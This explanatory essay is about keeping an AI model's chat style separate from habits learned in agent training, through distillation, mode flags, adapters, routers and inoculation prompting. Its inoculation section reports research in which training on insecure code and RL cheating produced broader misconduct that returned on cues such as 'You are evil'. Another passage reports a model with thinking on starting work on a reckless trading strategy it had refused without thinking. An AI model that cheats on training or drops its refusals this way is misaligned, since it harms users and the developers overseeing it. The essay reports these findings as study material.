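Some changes in style may be easy to reverse. Qiu describes researchers who fine-tuned a Qwen3-8B assistant on internal documents and saw its score for following instructions fall from 85 to 79. They then used distillation on unrelated prompts to train the assistant to match its earlier version, which raised the score to 83.

Other researchers fine-tuned several open models on everyday chat replies written by a different model. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their knowledge and their ability to follow instructions, but some became much worse at mathematics. This could happen even when the replies came from a much stronger model, so copying a model that was worse at mathematics doesn't fully explain the decline. The researchers think these models had adopted an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they couldn't use well.

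A little training on the students' own earlier replies to general chat prompts usually restored most of the lost performance, although those prompts had little to do with mathematics. Starting an answer with a few words in the original style also helped. The students therefore seem to have kept the ability and needed only to return to their old style to use it. One 70-billion-parameter model remained partly impaired after training that changed all its weights, so the remedy isn't certain to work.

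A model can also regain tool use quickly, but it may take longer to relearn when not to use tools. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) studied a model that had stopped using tools after SFT on 1.79 million examples of formal mathematics. Training on about 100 agent examples partly restored its tool use, but when none of the available tools was relevant to a request, it was right only 21.7% of the time, compared with 80% for the base model. Training on 18,000 examples raised this to 49.2%.

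If agent training changes a model's conversational style in a similarly shallow way, a short round of training on chat replies from the earlier model could restore much of it. This is a guess, since none of these experiments measured headings, tone or needless questions. A developer who tried it would also have to check that the model kept its agent skills, because recovery training tends to weaken whatever the model learned last.

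### Conversations in the middle of agent work

All these methods require each task to be matched to a teacher. In *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small model for phones and other devices, each training example gets its label from its source dataset, and the label determines the teacher. Beam's task families work in much the same way. But real users don't label their messages, and they don't always stay within one task family.

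In Beam's training, the agentic teacher scores every token of a coding rollout, including the messages to the user. If someone has been fixing a bug with an agent for an hour and then writes, "I'm presenting this to my boss tomorrow and I still don't get what went wrong," they need a calm, plain explanation. That is the alignment teacher's speciality, but in a coding rollout the agentic teacher alone would score the reply. The two teachers share the tool-use tasks, but even there one teacher scores the whole rollout, with no switch when the user wants to talk.

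Reflection AI's tests suggest that this could matter. While building a test of whether Beam's abilities depended on the kind of prompt, the company found that models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment teacher. It concludes that some features of the agentic teacher's prompts are "relatively deeply ingrained". A single friendly message after an hour of code may therefore be too weak a cue to switch the model to its chat behaviour.

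The loss compares probabilities one token at a time, so the two teachers could split the scoring within a single transcript, with the agentic teacher scoring the tool calls and the alignment teacher scoring the messages to the user. But the alignment teacher would then have to score messages that follow a long stretch of work it might have handled differently.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* says that a teacher's probabilities become unreliable when the student's text drifts away from the kind of text the teacher was trained on. The KwaiKAT team therefore compares the two models' most likely next tokens and gives less weight to positions where few of them match. If the overlap stays too low, the team excludes the rest of the rollout from training. In a long coding session, that safeguard could discard the alignment teacher's signal just when the user starts to talk. Beam's alignment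 teacher might be more reliable than most in this situation because it was trained on so many agent examples, but a developer would probably also need to train it on conversations that interrupt agent work.

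## Using prompts, modes and separate models to keep behaviours apart

A developer can also keep both sets of habits and control which one the user gets. One way is to put a signal in the input, such as a system prompt, a list of tools, a mode marker or a reasoning-effort setting. The model receives all of these as text, so it can learn to write differently after each one. Another way is to use separate weights for chat and agent work.

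### How a signal comes to control a habit

A toy model of one habit, such as ending a reply with a status report, shows what the training data has to contain:

log-odds of the habit = a + b × z

Here z is 1 when the signal for agent work is present and 0 otherwise, a is the model's tendency in any context, and b is the extra tendency that comes with the signal. Suppose the model starts out including a status report in 5% of replies in both contexts, and the developer trains it only on agent tasks until the rate there reaches 90%. This raises the log-odds on agent tasks by about 5.1. Because z is 1 during this training, every step moves a and b by equal amounts, so each rises by about 2.6. In chat z is 0, so only the rise in a has an effect, and the share of replies with a status report goes from 5% to about 41%.

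If the developer adds chat examples that contain no status reports, those examples keep a low, and b accounts for the whole change. A real model has far more than two adjustable numbers, so the leak could be much smaller than 41%. But agent examples alone don't train the model to rely on the signal.

The signal should also be the only reliable difference between the agent examples and the chat examples. If all the agent examples involve code and none of the chat examples do, the model can learn to rely on the code instead of the signal. One safeguard is to include each request twice, once with each signal, and give a different answer each time.

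Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested this safeguard on small Qwen and Llama models. They trained the models to reason at length after one marker and to answer directly after another. With the same number of examples, the direct answers were shorter when the two kinds of answer came from different questions than when each question had both, and accuracy was almost the same. The unpaired version also covered twice as many questions. All the questions in both versions were mathematics problems, so the topic did not indicate which kind of answer to give. Pairing both kinds of answer with each question may therefore be unnecessary, as long as both markers appear with the same kinds of request.

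### Qwen3's two modes

Qwen3, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in April 2025, combines two modes in one model. In thinking mode the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in non-thinking mode it answers straight away. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team first trained the larger models to reason, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of both kinds of answer, with a flag in the user's message or the system prompt to indicate which kind to give. The team also inserted several flags at random into longer conversations, and the model had to follow the latest one.

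After this stage, Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 on the team's test of switching modes during a conversation. A further round of RL, which rewarded following the flags among many other things, raised the score to 98.9. If that score is the percentage of replies in the right mode and errors are independent, about a fifth of 20-reply conversations would still contain at least one error. Over the two stages, the model's thinking-mode score on the hard problems of AIME 2024 also fell slightly, from 83.8% to 81.4%.

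The flag didn't fully separate the two styles. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3's non-thinking answers had an empty reasoning block but still included words such as "wait" and "hmm" in the visible text. To find the cause, they fine-tuned copies of one Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 examples each. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the copy trained only on direct answers wrote 430 tokens per problem, while the copy trained on both direct answers and answers with reasoning wrote 2,971 in non-thinking mode. The second copy was trained on fewer than half as many direct answers, which may explain part of the gap.

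The leaked reasoning was often useful, since the second copy solved 77% of the problems and the first solved 53%. Wang and colleagues then used more data and began with a phase of pure reasoning training. On MATH-500, this cut non-thinking answers from 1,086 tokens to 586 without lowering accuracy. On a set of science and mathematics questions, it also halved the length, but accuracy fell from 81% to 61%. Removing a leaked habit such as a needless status report should lower accuracy less, because the report doesn't help the model find the answer.

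### Separate Qwen models, and a return to combined ones

In July 2025 the Qwen team went back to separate models for direct answers and for reasoning. According to Qwen's documentation, the team did this because of community feedback and further research. VentureBeat reported that the split let the team optimise each model for its own purpose.

A separate model doesn't necessarily write more directly than a mode does. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, give results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 in non-thinking mode and for Qwen's separate instruct model of the same size. The table shows accuracy, with tokens per answer in brackets:

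| Test | Qwen3-4B, non-thinking mode | Separate instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% (12,506) | 63.3% (9,932) |
| MATH-500 | 82.6% (1,583) | 94.5% (1,813) |
| GPQA Diamond | 47.0% (2,679) | 42.3% (445) |
| MMLU-STEM | 86.0% (484) | 87.5% (296) |

The instruct model wrote much less than the combined model on the two multiple-choice tests and did far better on competition mathematics, but it used words such as "wait" more often on all four tests. The two models had different post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting them.

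By 2026 Qwen had returned to models with both thinking and non-thinking modes. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested Qwen3.7-Max and another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, with thinking on and off, and *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) did the same with Qwen3.8-27B. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes in one model, and its successor DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes an effort setting from 1 to 100 in its system prompt, as *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) shows. Ministral 3, however, still comes as separate instruct and reasoning models, and Olmo 3 7B Think always reasons.

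To create its three modes, DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and limits on text, then combined them with MOPD. For the highest-effort mode, it also starts the system prompt with an instruction to be thorough. Merging the weights of such specialists directly can leave the prompt unable to switch modes reliably. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) merged a thinking model with a non-thinking one, and the merged model could be wordy or concise in either mode. When they trained each model on a mix of 70% its own kind of example and 30% the other kind before merging, the merged model kept the two modes apart.

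### What else a switch changes

Switching modes can change how a model interprets words and whether it refuses a request, as well as the length of its answers. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tested how models interpret "some" and "or". People often take "some of the guests left" to mean that not all of them did, though it is also literally true if they all left. Turning thinking on made 30 of 40 open models more literal about "some", "or" or both. In one example from *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), Qwen3-4B refused to recommend a reckless stock-trading strategy with thinking off, but started working on it with thinking on. One example is weak evidence about refusal rates, but it is a good reason to test refusals in every mode.

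Later training can also remove a model's ability to switch between modes. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen3 models to assign medical codes to tumour diagnoses. Afterwards the models no longer reasoned before answering, even in thinking mode, presumably because the training examples contained only direct answers. A model with separate chat and agent modes could lose its chat mode in the same way during long training on agent tasks, unless that training includes both modes.

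### A separate chat model: GPT-5.5 Instant

OpenAI still maintains a separate model for everyday conversation. On May 5, it announced GPT-5.5 Instant as the new default in ChatGPT (*GPT‑5.5 Instant*, 2026), and its safety documentation distinguishes this model from GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant writes more concise replies than GPT-5.3 Instant, with less formatting and fewer unnecessary emojis and follow-up questions. In OpenAI's own tests, it also made 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance.

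In June OpenAI changed the model again to make it more conversational and better at giving advice, according to Mirchandani's *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's free GPT-5.5 model makes ChatGPT better at understanding context* describes what is probably the same update. The model became better at working out the goal behind a question, and at adapting when a user pushed back instead of repeating its earlier answer.

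With a separate chat model, OpenAI can make such changes without checking each time whether its agents still work. But OpenAI gives no rates for follow-up questions or formatting, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The earlier Instant models were also separate and still had these faults, which suggests that keeping agent training out of a chat model isn't enough to prevent them.

### Inoculation prompting

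Developers can also tie a habit that they don't want in any context to a prompt used only in training. In this method, called inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the unwanted habit, and the developer leaves it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in two papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

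The toy model helps explain why it works. When an SFT example shows a habit that the model has with probability p, the push on the log-odds is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.95 if p is 5%. If a prompt asking for the habit raises p to 90%, 1 − p falls to 0.10, because the prompt already accounts for most of what the example shows. Training can also tie some of what the model does learn to the prompt, which raises b instead of a. This fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that prompts which bring out the habit more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards.

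The first part of this explanation doesn't apply straightforwardly to RL. In Reflection AI's equation, a habit grows in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is the habit's prevalence. This product is 0.09 at a prevalence of 90% and about 0.05 at 5%. A prompt that makes the habit common could therefore speed up its growth in RL, so any benefit has to come from the model associating the habit, or its interpretation of the habit, with the prompt.

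*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting reduced wider misconduct by 75% to 90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' RL experiments on cheating. The paper also lists several weaknesses. The prompt can lead a model to try more bad strategies during RL, and it can suppress habits that the developer wanted to keep. It also has little effect when the model can't or won't follow it. For example, inoculation prompting failed to suppress hate speech in a safety-trained model because the model refused to produce any when prompted to.

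A further weakness is that the unwanted behaviour can come back in other contexts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a system prompt that told the model it was malicious and evil. With an ordinary prompt, the model hardly ever showed the broader misconduct that such training can cause. It did so easily when told "You are evil", and to some extent when told to write insecure code or even *secure* code. Riché and colleagues found that unwanted behaviour also came back with prompts that negated the training prompt or merely had a similar sentence structure.

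To keep an agent habit out of chat, a developer might add "finish with a detailed status report" to the system prompt during training and leave it out in chat. But the habit could then return whenever a user mentions a report. Riché and colleagues tested traits such as flattery, poetic style and hate speech, so it is unknown how well the method works on status reports or needless tool calls.

### Inoculation with an adapter

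Riché and colleagues replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of added weights. They trained one adapter to show only the unwanted trait, then froze it and attached it to the model. Next, they trained a second adapter on data that showed both the unwanted trait and a wanted one. Because the first adapter already supplied the unwanted trait, training put less pressure on the second to learn it. Finally, they discarded the first adapter and kept the second.

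Across nine set-ups, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits more than inoculation prompting did on average, but it also kept less of the wanted ones. In the three set-ups that tested whether unwanted traits came back, the researchers found no triggers that it had added. The margins of error were wide, so it is uncertain how much better the basic version is.

Riché and colleagues compared their method with other methods, of which a KL penalty on ordinary chat prompts had the worst results. That ranking may not apply to chat defaults, because they wanted the good trait to spread to other contexts and a KL penalty restricts all spreading. A developer who wants agent training to leave chat behaviour unchanged may want that restriction.

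### Switching weights for each use

Adapters can also stay in use, with one for agent work and another for chat. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 adds two thin matrices with a total of 0.8% as many entries. If the developer trains only the agent adapter and leaves the main weights frozen, turning the adapter off restores the earlier chat model exactly. The study of search and reasoning described earlier got better answers from separate adapters than from shared weights, but it didn't test conversation. A small adapter may also be unable to hold everything a model could learn from long agent training.

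In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang and colleagues went further and gave each mode its own copy of the feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of a model's weights. The last mode marker in the input selects one copy for the entire reply. The modes share the attention layers, which relate words to one another, so the model needs about a third fewer weights than two complete models.

The researchers compared this design with a conventional model fine-tuned from the same Qwen3-4B checkpoint. On AIME 2024, direct answers averaged 4,101 tokens with this design and 8,665 with the conventional model. They also contained fewer words such as "wait" (0.35 per answer versus 6.0) and were more accurate (45% versus 35%). Accuracy in thinking mode was about 60% for both. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, this design gave longer direct answers to GPQA questions than the conventional model did. The researchers measured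 leaked reasoning, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about leaked agent habits.

### Routing and its mistakes

If chat and agent work use two complete models, training the agent model can't change the chat model's weights. Either the user, through a menu, or a program called a router then has to choose a model for each request. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) uses RL to train a router whose choices include a Qwen model that always reasons and a DeepSeek model that always answers directly. DeepSeek-V4 makes a smaller choice of this kind internally, using a special marker that makes it decide whether a message needs a web search.

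A router's mistakes bring some of the leakage back:

rate that chat users see = (1 − m) × chat model's rate + m × agent model's rate

Suppose the chat model adds a status report to 5% of its replies and the agent model to 60%. If the system sends 3% of chat requests to the agent model by mistake, users see a status report in about 6.7% of replies. The average rises by less than two percentage points, but users whose requests went to the wrong model see a status report in 60% of those replies.

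| Option | Main extra cost | How habits can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A longer input | The model follows it only partly |
| Mode marker or effort setting | Training on both behaviours | Both modes share all their weights |
| Inoculation prompt | Writing and testing the prompt | Similar prompts bring the habit back |
| Switched adapter | About 1% more weights per adapter | The software picks the wrong adapter |
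| Separate feed-forward layers | About a third more weights than one model | The modes share attention layers |
| Separate models | A second full model | The router picks the wrong model |

### A chat message during an agent task

Suppose an agent is two hours into checking a small company's invoices when the owner writes, "Is it normal to be this nervous before an audit?" A few minutes later she adds, "Oh, and leave out March." The agent should answer the first message briefly and kindly, without using tools. The second sounds just as casual but changes the task.

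A system prompt covers the whole session, so it marks both task instructions and personal remarks as agent work. The developer can easily add an instruction to answer personal remarks briefly, but the model then has to recognise them by itself, and its training may never have included a personal remark in the middle of a task.

The software can give each message its own mode marker, and Qwen3's training on conversations with several flags suits this well. But if the software wrongly marks an instruction such as "leave out March" as chat, the model may reply pleasantly without changing the task.

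Once a conversation involves tools, DeepSeek-V4 treats all of it as agent work and keeps its earlier reasoning, even after new messages from the user. In ordinary chat, it discards old reasoning at each new message. Keeping the reasoning helps with the request about March, because the model can still use its earlier work. However, the reply about nerves then follows thousands of tokens of that reasoning and may pick up its style. DeepSeek also warns that some agent programs send tool results as user messages. The model may then treat agent work as chat and lose its reasoning partway through the task.

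Inoculation prompting is least reliable in this situation. The training prompt is gone, but the agent's system prompt may resemble it because it also mentions tasks and reports. If the owner then asks a question about her nerves, the model could respond with a status report.

Software can turn off an agent adapter for a single reply, but doing so in a long session can require a lot of computation. A model normally stores intermediate results for the text so far to avoid processing it again, and those results depend on the weights that produced them. If the session is 200,000 tokens long, the software must either reprocess all of it for a two-sentence answer or reuse results computed with the adapter on. Switching between separate feed-forward layers causes the same problem.

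A separate chat model could answer the owner while the agent keeps working, and the agent's style would affect the chat model only through the text it received. The chat model would need the session's history or a summary, which also takes time to process. The agent would also need to see the request about March. It is probably safest to send every message to both models, so that the chat model replies and the agent decides whether the task has changed. The chat model should then wait for the agent's confirmation before telling the owner that March has been left out.
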